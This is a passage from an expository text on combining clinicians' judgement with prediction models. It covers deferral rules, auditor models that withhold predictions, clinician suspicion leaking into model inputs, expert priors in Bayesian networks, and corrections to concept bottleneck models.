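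The last step is to fit a separate formula in each group that predicts the outcome from the clinician's judgement. For Ruth's group it gives 40% if the clinician suspects sepsis and 11% if she doesn't. This reduces the average squared difference between prediction and outcome from 0.160 to 0.143. Alur and colleagues prove that the improvement over any predictor in the class is at least four times the squared covariance (0.014 here), minus 2α to allow for groups that may not be perfectly uniform. Where the covariance is zero, the formula gives the same prediction whatever the clinician's judgement.

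A positive result can mean either that the clinician knows something the record lacks or that she uses the record in a way that no predictor in the class can reproduce. Only the first explanation is possible if the patients' records are identical, but few patients have identical records.

That problem arose when Alur and colleagues applied the method to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. An emergency doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient. The standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine items such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Guidelines allow patients with a score of 0 or 1 to go home. The researchers treated each admission as the doctor's prediction of a bad outcome, defined as urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

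The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome. Their decisions caught 99% of the bad outcomes but spared only 24% of the other patients a hospital stay. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught 98% and spared 33%, so on these figures the doctors seem to add little.

The researchers then looked for differences among similar patients. Sorting 2,893 patients by the nine items produced 669 groups with identical values, most with only a handful of people. So they formed seven larger groups, designed so that no decision tree with up to three levels of questions could usefully divide them further. Among the 724 patients they had set aside for testing, the doctors' decisions were still associated with outcomes within groups, most clearly in one of the seven. But adding those decisions to the predictions reduced the squared error only from 0.144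 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is fairly good evidence that the doctors noticed something the small trees did not capture, but weak evidence that using what they noticed would improve predictions across all patients. A more flexible model with access to the full record might match some of the doctors' advantage. The result may also be partly circular, since a patient must be in hospital to have an urgent procedure there. The researchers argue that this risk is reduced because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and because the researchers could see which discharged patients came back.

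### Handing over a case

A hospital could use a simple form of deferral by choosing, for each of the seven groups, whether to admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the doctor, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. One policy left a single group to the doctor and automated 86% of the decisions. It caught 97.4% of the bad outcomes, compared with 99.7% for the doctors, and admitted 53.6% of the patients who had no bad outcome, compared with 77.0%. For every 1,000 patients, that means about ten more missed bad outcomes and 136 fewer unnecessary admissions. The guideline standard for automated triage is to catch at least 99% of bad outcomes, so Alur and colleagues caution that the policy may be unsuitable for real use.

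The general rule for deferral compares two probabilities. Let x be a patient's recorded values, y the correct answer, m the model's answer and h the clinician's. The model should hand over the case when

P(h = y | x) − c > P(m = y | x)

Here c is the burden of asking the clinician, measured in wrong answers. If 20 consultations are as bad as one wrong answer, c is 0.05. A clinician who is right 90% of the time about patients like this one should take over from a model that is right 80% of the time, but not from one that is right 87%. The same rule can apply to a single finding, such as an X-ray reading, instead of the whole case.

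When some mistakes are worse than others, the hospital should compare average losses instead of the probabilities of being right. Among the 100 patients who resemble Ruth, the clinician is right 74% of the time and the model 80%, so under the simple rule the hospital would never consult the clinician. But the model misses 20 cases of sepsis, at a loss of 3 units each, for a total of 60. The clinician misses 8 cases and treats 18 patients needlessly, at a loss of 1 unit each, for a total of 42. The clinician's decisions therefore lower the average loss by 0.18 units per patient, and the hospital should consult the clinician if the loss from a consultation is smaller than that.

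To learn such a rule, developers need each past patient's recorded values, the clinician's judgement and the true outcome. Hospitals store plenty of recorded values but seldom the clinician's judgement. They record what a doctor did, so Alur and colleagues had to use admission as a stand-in for what the doctor thought. The clinician must also have made the judgement without seeing the model's prediction, since otherwise it partly reflects the model. A rule learned from specialists on weekday mornings may assign cases to a less accurate junior doctor at night.

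The rule has another weakness that more data will not fix. It chooses cases by x, the values the model has, so it fails when the clinician's advantage comes from something outside x. Suppose that 10 of the 100 patients have mottled skin and 9 of those 10 have sepsis. The clinician suspects sepsis in all ten and is right about nine. She is right about only 65 of the other 90, while the model's "no" is right about 79. The best arrangement would give her the ten mottled patients and leave the rest to the model, making 88 answers right. But the model has no variable for mottling, so the rule cannot single out those ten. It can hand over all 100 patients and get 74 right, or keep them all and get 80 right. It therefore keeps them all, and the clinician is never asked about the ten patients for whom she has useful information that the model lacks.

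The rule works better when the clinician's advantage is visible in the record, for example when the record lists a rare blood disorder that the model handles poorly. When the advantage comes from a fact outside the record, such as mottling, the clinician has to step in on her own initiative. Alternatively, the hospital can ask about mottling in every patient and add the answer to the model's inputs, or collect a clinician's judgement on every patient and combine it with the model's prediction, as Alur and colleagues do. Both alternatives add work for every patient.

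### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

When the clinician always makes the decision, a hospital can instead hide predictions that seem likely to mislead her. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated this using records of about 60,000 emergency visits in Nashville and nearly 400,000 in Boston. One model predicted at triage whether a patient would die or need intensive care within a day. Another predicted at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days. An auditor model estimated which of these predictions were likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and the system withheld them.

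The researchers took the clinicians' own assessments from the records, using the urgency level assigned at triage and the decision to discharge or admit, but they simulated the clinicians' responses to the predictions. The simulated clinician always accepted a prediction for patients who were elderly, took several medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted one time in five for everyone else. She changed her assessment only if the model rated the patient as sicker than she had. The researchers based these rules on earlier studies of how doctors respond to alerts and on advice from an emergency physician.

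The table gives the scores for ranking patients by risk (0.5 is chance). The last column shows the best of three auditors.

| Task | Model alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Some hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

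Hiding predictions withheld useful advice at triage, where the model was better than the clinicians, but prevented most of the damage the model would have done at discharge, where the clinicians were better. It beat both the clinicians and the model only for discharge in Nashville, and its lead over the clinicians there was less than one hundredth. In Boston, the hospital would have done better to switch the discharge model off. Most of the benefit therefore came from limiting the influence of a model that was worse than its users. A hospital could identify such a model by comparing its performance with that of the clinicians.

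The comparison between clinicians and the model may be biased. About half the patients in both cities were labelled as returning within 30 days, which is remarkably high. If that label partly reflects the original decision to admit, it makes the clinicians look more accurate than they are. The triage comparison may instead understate their accuracy, because a clinician who can choose only among five urgency levels can't rank patients as finely as a model that gives a continuous probability.

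Brown and colleagues also tried an artificial model that gave the right answer 95% of the time. Showing all its predictions raised the triage score in Nashville from 0.77 to 0.94. With an auditor, the score reached at most 0.84, and with one auditor it stayed at 0.77. The model's mistakes were random, so no auditor could have identified them, and the auditors hid many correct predictions. A hospital that adds an auditor to a very good model may likewise lose some of the model's benefit.

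Hiding predictions might also be unfair if some groups of patients lost the model's help more often than others. The researchers measured gaps between groups defined by race, age and sex in the shares of true cases caught and of false alarms. With the realistic models, hiding some predictions was often fairer than showing them all. When the model was more accurate than the clinicians, at least one form of hiding improved on the clinicians' accuracy without widening the gaps. When the clinicians were more accurate, their unaided decisions were either fairer than at least one form of hiding or not significantly different in fairness. Hiding the most uncertain predictions was the fairest of the three methods in four of eight experiments, but the advantage was statistically significant in only two.

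The simulated clinician did not react when the screen showed no prediction. A real clinician might find a blank screen reassuring, or assume that any prediction she sees has passed a check, which could increase automation bias. Experiments with clinicians can test this, but a simulation with fixed rules of behaviour can't.

### When the inputs already contain the clinician's suspicion

Some of what a clinician knows reaches the model through the tests, specialist opinions and extra checks she requests. This is why the time of a laboratory order can matter more to a prediction than the result. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that a model trained on such records can seem to predict what a clinician already suspects.

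Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how much clinicians' actions could contribute to a prediction. They trained a neural network on 42.9 million hospital stays, using basic details about the patient and provider and the items billed on the first day. The data included the charge for a blood test but not its result, and contained no vital signs or notes. The network scored 0.89 for predicting death in hospital, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full record. For predicting a stay of a week or more, the scores were 0.82 and 0.86.

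The two models used different hospitals and patients, so the gap is only approximate. Many tests are also routine, so not every charge reflects a hunch. But the researchers also cite a finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at an unusual hour were less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count.

Such a signal can arise in Ruth's group, where the clinician suspected sepsis in 60% of the patients who had it and 22.5% of those who didn't. Suppose she orders an urgent lactate test for 90% of the patients she suspects and 10% of the others. Then she orders it for 58% of patients with sepsis and 28% of those without, so the order alone has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. It raises the model's estimate from 20% to 34% before the laboratory runs the test, which crosses the 25% threshold and sets off an alert.

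The prediction has improved, but it gives the clinician no new information. Her own estimate is already 40% for a patient she suspects, and the alert only reflects her suspicion. If she treats it as new evidence, she counts her own judgement twice and arrives at 58%. Yang and colleagues state the general result that the model's output adds nothing for someone who already has the clinician's assessment and the model's other inputs, provided that clinicians' actions carry no information about the outcome beyond those two. The alert could still help a colleague who doesn't know about the suspicion. It could also mislead, as in Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' example of a doctor who orders a test, gets a normal result and stops worrying, while the model keeps the patient's risk high because the test was ordered.

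The usual checks do not catch this. Developers know to look for information from the future, such as a discharge code that enters a prediction made days earlier, but the order is already in the record when the model runs. Measuring how far ahead of the diagnosis an alert comes can also mislead. If a doctor orders blood cultures at one o'clock, the alert appears at two and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at eight, the alert counts as six hours early even though it came an hour after the doctor ordered the cultures.

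A more informative test counts only the predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) ran this test on the first version of a sepsis model that the records company Epic had supplied to hundreds of US hospitals. The model scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It scored 0.47, no better than chance, when the study excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to plan treatment.

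The updated version did much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.92. Counting only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the range only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. In the sepsis cases it caught, the model typically flagged the patient 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the clinicians' first order. It still raised many false alarms: at a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. But these results count against the idea that sepsis models in general only repeat what doctors already suspect.

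An order is an imperfect marker of suspicion. A doctor may worry for an hour before ordering anything, and some hospitals test lactate routinely. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the marker in advance and repeating the analysis with others. They add that deleting orders from the inputs isn't enough, because a worried team also measures pulse and blood pressure more often. Hospitals with few staff may need a model most, but one that depends on suspicion would be weakest there, because staff may not yet have suspected anything.

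The test that Alur and colleagues propose is harder to interpret when the model's inputs include diagnostic tests that clinicians chose to order. The model then already contains some of the clinicians' judgement, and the rest may appear to add nothing within each group. If a hospital therefore decided it could manage without the clinicians, it would also lose the orders on which the model's accuracy depended.

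## Building expert knowledge into a model

Because asking a clinician about every patient takes time, developers can ask her once, before using the model on any patient, and build her answers into it. Her answers can determine which variables the model contains, how they depend on each other, its starting probabilities, and which conclusions it must not draw.

### What experts supply

In a Bayesian network, experts often choose the variables and the arrows between them. *Predicting the causative pathogen among children with pneumonia* (Wu, Mascaro and colleagues, 2023) describes a network built to help doctors judge whether a child's pneumonia is bacterial, since antibiotics do nothing against viruses. Six to eight specialists shaped it through four workshops and five surveys. The network includes some variables that hospitals don't record, such as how prone a child is to severe disease,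 because these are part of how the illness develops.

An algorithm can also look for the arrows in patient records, but it needs a lot of data. In *Clinical decision support models for oropharyngeal cancer treatment*, Gaebel, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2022) tried this with the records of 94 throat cancer patients. Depending on the input, the algorithm drew too many arrows or none, so the researchers drew the graph by hand.

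Leaving out an arrow also makes a claim, that one variable has no direct effect on another, and more data will not correct that claim if it is wrong. Without the arrow from steroids to white cell count, the model's predictions from high counts like Ruth's would stay wrong however many such patients were added to the data.

Experts can also supply the probabilities. Because people tend to be overconfident when they estimate quantities, some teams follow a formal protocol. In *Expert Judgment Supporting a Bayesian Network to Model the Survival*, Secchettin, Paiella and colleagues (2025) used a protocol called SHELF with nine pancreatic surgeons. Each surgeon read a summary of the research and privately gave a plausible range, a median and quartiles for quantities such as tumour size. The group then discussed the anonymous answers. Software fitted a curve to each surgeon's figures and averaged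 the curves with equal weight. At publication, the team had not yet tested the network on patients.

Sometimes an expert is sure of the direction of an effect but not its size. A sign constraint records only the direction. For example, it can require that a higher lactate never lower the probability of sepsis if everything else stays the same. A well-known pneumonia model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. A constraint that asthma cannot lower the risk would have removed this misleading pattern, but it would also have made the model less accurate on the hospital's own records, where patients with asthma did die less often.

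Experts can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Sepsis makes some patients abnormally cold, so a constraint that a higher temperature always raises the probability of sepsis would make the model underestimate their risk. Constraints can also have side effects. In one simulation in the next section, a constraint removed the benefit of correcting the model's findings.

### Weighing a belief against data

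Suppose a surgeon at Ruth's hospital believes that 30% of patients with a fever and a fast pulse two days after bowel surgery have sepsis. To combine her belief with the hospital's records, the developers need to know how firmly she holds it. They can express this as a number of patients. With a weight of 20, her belief counts as much as the records of 20 such patients, 6 with sepsis and 14 without.

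Statisticians write this prior as Beta(6, 14). A Beta(a, b) distribution describes uncertainty about a proportion. As *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* explains, its mean is a/(a + b) and its weight in patients is a + b. To update it, the developers add the new patients to the imaginary ones:

estimate = (6 + new cases of sepsis) / (20 + new patients)

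If the records contain 100 such patients, 10 of whom had sepsis, the estimate falls from 30% to 16/120, or 13%. If they contain only five patients, none with sepsis, it falls to 6/25, or 24%. The records alone would give 10% and 0%. The zero would be a serious mistake, because zero odds stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them, so no later finding could raise the model's estimate for such a patient.

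The weight matters as much as the belief. If the surgeon's 30% had the weight of 200 patients, the same 10 cases in 100 would lower it only to 23%. Few clinicians think of their beliefs in terms of numbers of patients, but developers can work out the weight from a range the clinician gives. A clinician who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be inside or outside the range of 23% to 37% has a belief with the weight of about 20 patients.

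Expert opinion can carry as little weight in a model as data from a few patients. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* reports what 15 experts agreed about a rare inflammation of the arteries in children before a trial of two drugs. Their average estimate of the remission rate on one drug was 63%, but they thought it could plausibly lie anywhere from 30% to 91%. That belief carried as much weight as data from about five patients. They were more confident about how the two drugs compared, and that belief was equivalent to data from 39 patients on each drug. *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion*, which describes the same exercise, reports that the clinicians found these patient equivalents especially useful when thinking about their own beliefs.

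Wu and colleagues gave expert estimates very little weight for 39 of the 62 variables in the pneumonia network. They counted the experts' probabilities as a single data point and updated them with the records of 230 children. At that weight, the surgeon's 30% would drop to 5% after five patients without sepsis. Of the other variables, 16 relied on data alone and seven on experts alone.

The experts' assumptions still mattered, because hospital records rarely show directly which germ caused a child's pneumonia. When the researchers varied the germs' assumed ability to cause pneumonia by up to 20%, the predicted probability that typical bacteria were involved ranged from 12% to 50%. The network's ranking score for bacterial pneumonia was 0.80 once laboratory results were available, but only 25 children had confirmed bacterial pneumonia.

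### Why probability tables grow so fast

The size of a variable's probability table depends on its parents. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the formula:

number of probabilities = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ × (c − 1)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of possible values of the n parents, and c is the number for the variable itself. A yes-or-no variable with two yes-or-no parents needs four probabilities. With ten such parents it needs 1,024, and each further yes-or-no parent doubles the number. If one of the ten parents has eight values instead of two, it needs 4,096 probabilities.

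No expert can give thousands of careful estimates, and a small set of patient records cannot replace those estimates. Ninety-four patients can fill at most 94 rows of a 1,024-row table, mostly with one patient each. Gaebel and colleagues faced this problem with a network that predicted which treatments a hospital in Leipzig would give a patient with cancer of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth. The first version, whose variables had 109 possible values in total, predicted only 53% of treatment choices correctly.

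The researchers first asked clinicians which details they could merge. They then reduced eight categories of lymph-node disease to one question, whether surgeons could remove the affected nodes. They also combined several variables about the tumour's spread, including whether it had invaded the carotid artery, into a single variable for whether surgeons could remove the tumour.

Gaebel and colleagues then borrowed from a family of mathematical shortcuts that treat each cause as acting independently. The simplest is the noisy-OR. Suppose pneumonia alone produces a fever in 60% of patients and a wound infection alone in 50%. A patient with both avoids a fever only if neither cause produces one, so the probability of fever is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. Ten causes then need ten numbers instead of 1,024, as *Evaluating Flight Crew Performance by a Bayesian Network Model* points out for the general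 case. But the model can't represent two causes that are much worse together than separately. They applied the idea loosely, because following it strictly would have made the graph harder for doctors to read.

Accuracy rose to 60% after the first round of changes and 88% after the second, but the task had also become easier. The first version had to distinguish between kinds of surgery, while the last only predicted yes or no for each of four treatments. The ranking score for surgery in general, which every version predicted, rose only from 0.93 to 0.96. Rare cases remained a problem, and the final network was wrong about both patients whose main treatment was radiotherapy.

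A prediction counted as correct if it matched what the doctors had done, so even a perfect score would show only that the network reproduced their choices, including any poor ones.

### Using clinical findings as the prior

A different design keeps clinical knowledge and learned patterns in separate parts and combines them with Bayes' rule. Lin, Walker and colleagues presented it in *Prior-informed machine learning for clinically interpretable medical diagnosis* (October 2026) as a way to use machine learning while preserving the role of clinical judgement. One part provides a prior based on clinical findings. The other is an algorithm that takes measurements of how well tissue conducts electricity, which clinicians can't interpret by eye, and returns a positive or negative result. The algorithm's sensitivity and specificity determine how far its result moves the prior.

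The largest test included 1,677 women who had been screened for cervical disease. The prior came from a smear test and a clinician's examination of the cervix under magnification. One of the algorithms, a decision tree, had a sensitivity of about 70% and a specificity of about 50%. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.4 and a negative result one of 0.6. These ratios would move a prior of 30% to 38% or 20%, so the final probability depended mostly on the clinical findings.

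The ranking scores reflect this. Across four algorithms, the electrical measurements alone scored between 0.64 and 0.68, and the combination scored about 0.84. On 112 women from a London hospital, the measurements alone scored 0.56 to 0.60, and the combination scored about 0.80. A prior based on the clinician's examination alone scored 0.75 in the main group. The combined model also used the smear test, so its improvement over 0.75 didn't come entirely from the algorithm.

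The electrical measurements predicted premature birth no better than chance in 438 pregnancies. The combination scored between 0.67 and 0.70, about the same as the 0.69 from knowing only whether the woman had given birth prematurely before.

Feeding the clinical findings into the algorithm as extra inputs sometimes worked better than keeping them separate. On the cervical data, this approach scored between 0.82 and 0.86. Such a model can learn how much the two sources of evidence overlap, whereas Lin and colleagues assume they are independent once the diagnosis is known. If the clinician and the electrical device respond to the same change in the tissue, the separate design counts that change twice.

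In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the prior by counting how many patients with the same findings had the disease in the training records. Clinicians contributed their judgement by examining the cervix, but none stated a probability, so the prior was less of an expert's belief than its name suggests. Because the prior is separate from the algorithm, a hospital with a different disease rate can change the prior without retraining the algorithm. Lin and colleagues tried a prior from an existing app for predicting premature birth and obtained similar scores.

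### An expert's graph and six neurosurgeons

A model built from an expert's knowledge may also inherit the gaps in that knowledge. Uchiyama, Fujiki and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians*, looked for this in 1,738 patients who had received Gamma Knife treatment, which focuses radiation on tumours, for cancer that had spread to the brain. The researchers based the network's structure on an expert neurosurgeon's knowledge and estimated its probabilities from data on 80% of the patients. The network and six other neurosurgeons then predicted how long each of the remaining patients had lived.

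Half of the patients lived for seven months or less. The second column of the table shows the average error, and the third shows a measure that gives extra weight to large errors. The fourth is negative when the predictions are worse than predicting the average survival time for every patient.

| | Average error (months) | Error weighted towards large misses (months) | Share of variation explained |
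|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 9.0 | 14.9 | −0.23 |
| Six neurosurgeons | 7.2 to 10.6 | 13.0 to 14.4 | −0.14 to 0.07 |
| Random forest, learned from data alone | 6.7 | 10.8 | 0.26 |

Uchiyama and colleagues place the network within the range of the neurosurgeons. This holds for average error, but all six neurosurgeons did better than the network on the measure that penalises large errors. The random forest did better still, but the comparison is approximate because its figures come from repeated splits of the data rather than the same test.

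The neurosurgeons tended to underestimate survival, while the network's errors were more balanced. But both badly underestimated survival for patients who lived unusually long. The researchers conclude that both lacked some information about what makes these patients different, and suggest adding variables such as molecular markers of the tumour.

This is plausible, since the neurosurgeons and the network worked from the same recorded facts, but the evidence is weak. A few patients live far longer than the rest, and any method that predicts a typical survival will underestimate how long they live. The researchers compared the neurosurgeons' pattern of errors only with the network's, so the random forest may have underestimated the same patients' survival. Sorting survival times into bands, as the network did, also loses detail about the longest ones.

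It is also unclear how much of the graph came from the expert. The paper first describes an algorithm drafting the graph from data and a physician adjusting it, but later describes the physician constructing it himself. The study shows that a model built with an expert can make the same errors as his colleagues, but not that those errors came from him.

### When clinicians and data disagree

In an earlier paper, *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) used experts to check what a model had learned. They trained an algorithm on data from 24,508 intensive care patients to predict death in hospital. It produced 126 rules, each describing a group of patients by a few features, such as age under 74 with a low coma score. Fifteen clinicians, who took 41 minutes on average, judged whether each group had a higher or lower risk of death than patients in general,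 without seeing the data. The researchers then ranked the groups by the clinicians' estimates and by actual death rates, and examined the rules where the two rankings differed most.

Some of the disagreements exposed faults in the data. Patients with very low coma scores died less often than the clinicians expected. This was because the database gave the lowest possible score to anyone with a breathing tube, whose responses staff couldn't assess. Of the patients with a tube, 19% died, compared with 28% of those with a low score and no tube.

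Another fault involved a measure of how well the lungs supply oxygen to the blood. It was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average value. The clinicians had treated the measure as a sign of lung function, but the algorithm could use it to guess who had a breathing tube, because most patients without a measurement did not have one.

In other cases the clinicians seem to have been wrong. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise fairly stable, and underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin in the blood. Each disagreement therefore has to be investigated to find out who is right.

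Gennatas and colleagues also tested whether removing the disputed rules improved predictions. Predictions got worse for other patients from the same database, but improved for patients treated in later years and for the original patients after the database's managers had reprocessed their records. With fewer disputed rules, the model also needed about 400 training patients instead of about 800 to reach its best performance on the reprocessed records. But performance fell when the researchers kept only the 53 rules on which clinicians and data agreed most closely. The clinicians' knowledge helped when the data changed, as long as it was not used to remove too many of the rules the algorithm had learned. All the patients came from one hospital, so it is unknown how many rules should be removed elsewhere.

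*Preferential Mixture-of-Experts* (Pradier, Zazo and colleagues, 2021) describes a model designed to follow human rules as often as possible. For each patient, a component called a gate chooses between a rule written by people and a prediction learned from data. Training pushes the gate towards the rule, provided that a measure of prediction error stays within 10% of its level without this preference.

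In predicting whether HIV treatment would suppress the virus, the gate gave human rules about 62% of the weight on average, compared with 53% without the preference. The ranking score was 0.74 with the preference, 0.69 without it, and 0.64 for the learned predictor alone.

The second test concerned antipsychotic drugs for people with depression. The human rule was to prescribe one for anxiety or insomnia and avoid it for patients who were overweight. On its own, this rule was right 50% of the time. The preferential model still gave it 45% to 48% of the weight and scored 0.72, compared with 0.71 for a model without the preference. Following the rule more often therefore did not reduce accuracy, but this does not show that the rule is good, because the model was predicting what doctors had prescribed and the study did not measure whether the drug helped.

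### Judgement from one date

Expert knowledge also goes out of date. Wu and colleagues defined the influenza season as June to September, the usual pattern in Australia before COVID-19. Gaebel and colleagues left out patients from before 2017 because the staging system for throat cancer had changed. Secchettin and colleagues separated patients diagnosed before and after the end of 2014, when a new chemotherapy came into use. The next important drug would require another division, and the surgeons' estimates would be out of date until someone asked the surgeons for new ones.

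New data corrects an old belief only gradually. After the first 100 patients in the example above, the estimated rate of sepsis was 13%. Suppose better surgical care then reduces the true rate to 5%, and the next 100 patients include five cases. The formula gives 21/220, or 9.5%, almost twice the current rate. Patients from before the change count as much as those after it, so developers would need to give less weight to both the old cases and the surgeon's belief.

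Defenders of these models can reply that people can inspect their contents. A clinician who doubts a Bayesian network's prediction can look for the arrow or probability responsible, and developers can change it. Gennatas and colleagues found a miscoded coma score by following up disagreements. Uchiyama and colleagues propose using the gaps between predicted and actual survival to revise their network, but have not yet done so.

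This is an advantage over a model with no readable parts, but clinicians will inspect only what they doubt. When they share the model's error, as the neurosurgeons did with the long survivors, they see nothing wrong on the screen. They can discover the mistake only from the patients' outcomes, which may take months or years to arrive.

Revision also takes work. Drury and colleagues cite British government guidance that formal consultation of experts takes a lot of time and resources. Software may reduce this work. *Large language models with retrieval-augmented generation enhance expert modelling of Bayesian network* (2025) describes a tool that suggests parts of a network to clinicians, and four clinicians tried it. Even with faster revision, the model would still have no information about the mottled skin that Ruth's clinician has just seen.

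## Simulations of correcting a model's intermediate findings

When Ruth's clinician saw no pneumonia on the X-ray and reversed the software's reading, the probability of sepsis fell from 20% to 9%. The clinician could do this only because the model kept the reading as a separate, visible step. Most neural networks go straight from an image to a diagnosis, with no entry for pneumonia that a doctor could change. Researchers have designed models with such entries and used simulations to measure how much corrections improve their predictions. Many of these simulations use pictures of birds and other animals, because few medical datasets record both the intermediate findings and the diagnosis.

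### From image to findings to diagnosis

A concept is a finding that a person can recognise, such as a bone spur or a narrowed joint space on a knee X-ray. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts and then computes the diagnosis from them. If x is the image, the two steps are:

concepts = g(x)

diagnosis = f(concepts)

To correct a finding, a person replaces the model's value for that concept and the computer runs f again. The model does not change, so the correction applies only to this patient. In Ruth's case f was Bayes' rule, but more often it is a weighted sum or a small neural network, which developers train on cases that record both the concepts and the diagnosis.

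Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older design and studied how corrections could improve it. They used 36,369 knee X-rays for which radiologists had graded ten findings and the overall severity of osteoarthritis, on a scale from 0 to 3. The model's typical error was about 0.42 of a grade, slightly less than the 0.44 of a comparable network that predicted severity without using the findings. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error to about 0.3.

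A computer, not a radiologist, made these corrections by replacing the model's findings with values already stored in the dataset, which the researchers treated as the truth. Later accounts sometimes omit this detail. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), for example, attributes the improvement to domain experts who edited the model's predictions. Most of the stored values came from a single radiologist, so Koh and colleagues took the result as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They added that only studies with people could show this.

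The knee is also a favourable case for correcting findings, because radiologists use these same findings to assign the severity grade. Supplying the true findings therefore gives the model much of the answer. Sepsis has no comparable rule for diagnosing it from findings, and even a perfect reading of Ruth's X-ray would leave her diagnosis uncertain.

A correction changes the model's information but not the patient. It is like observing Ruth's temperature rather than lowering it with paracetamol. Koh and colleagues note that swelling could help a model recognise arthritis even if the swelling does not cause the disease.

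### Leakage

Replacing a wrong finding with the right one can make a model's diagnosis worse. One cause is how developers train f. If they train it on g's output, it adapts to g's mistakes and may predict poorly from the true findings, while an f trained on the true findings gets no practice with those mistakes. On the knee X-rays, the version trained on true findings was slightly less accurate before any corrections but more accurate once the computer had corrected all ten findings. In another version, which gave the findings very little weight during training, correcting them slightly increased the error.

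A related problem is leakage, where a model's concept scores carry information about the diagnosis beyond what the concepts mean. Suppose Ruth's X-ray software learned during training to score pneumonia at 0.95 when the lungs also showed other signs of sepsis, and at 0.75 when they didn't. The score would still look like a probability of pneumonia, but f would have learned to treat 0.95 as a sign of sepsis. If a clinician then agrees that a patient with a score of 0.75 has pneumonia, the software records her agreement as 1. The predicted probability of sepsis jumps, although she has only confirmed what the model had already found.

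One remedy is to pass f a plain yes or no for each concept, which removes such signals but also discards the model's uncertainty. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalizes surplus information during training. In its simulations on bird photographs, accuracy then rose steadily as the computer corrected more groups of concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the model predicts each concept from an internal representation, but the design doesn't define what that representation should become when a person changes the concept, so developers have to choose a rule. A common rule sets the score to the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training if the person says the finding is present, and to the 5th percentile if she says it is absent.

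### How one correction can update related findings

In the basic design, correcting one concept does not change the others. If Ruth's software had reported both pneumonia and fluid around the lung, rejecting the pneumonia finding would not change the fluid finding, although the two conditions often occur together. A doctor would have to check and correct each finding separately, which takes too long when there are dozens.

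Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, let related concepts move together. For each image, their network predicts a central value for the log-odds of every concept (the natural logarithm of its odds), along with the variances and covariances of those log-odds. It treats them as jointly normal, or Gaussian. When a person corrects concept 1, the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution gives the new central value for concept 2:

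new m₂ = m₂ + (s₁₂ / s₁₁) × (corrected value₁ − m₁)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two concepts' central log-odds before the correction, s₁₁ is the variance of the first concept's log-odds, and s₁₂ is the covariance of the two concepts' log-odds. The variance of the second concept's log-odds shrinks from s₂₂ to s₂₂ − s₁₂² / s₁₁, because knowing one concept leaves less uncertainty about the other. When a person corrects several concepts at once, matrices replace s₁₁ and s₁₂.

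Suppose the software gives an 80% probability of pneumonia and a 60% probability of fluid, which are log-odds of 1.39 and 0.41. Both log-odds have a variance of 4, and their covariance is 2. The clinician rejects the pneumonia, and the software records this as a probability of 5%, or log-odds of −2.94. The log-odds of pneumonia therefore fall by 4.33. Because the covariance is half the variance, the log-odds of fluid fall by half as much, from 0.41 to −1.76. This lowers the central estimate for fluid from 60% to 15%. f receives both changes.

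The usual percentile rule can lower the score of a finding that the clinician has just confirmed. Suppose the software gives pneumonia 97% and the clinician confirms it. If the 95th percentile of the training scores is 95%, the rule lowers the score to 95%, and the formula then also lowers the probability of fluid. Vandenhirtz and colleagues avoid this by searching for a value that fits her answer, never moves the score away from it, and stays within a range that is plausible under the model.

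They tested the method on photographs of 200 bird species described by 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. Before any corrections, it identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 67.7% for a similar model that treated the concepts separately. Its accuracy also rose faster as concepts were corrected to their true values, particularly over the first few corrections. Starting with the concepts whose probability was closest to 50% helped. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) shows how to add the covariances to a model that has already been trained.

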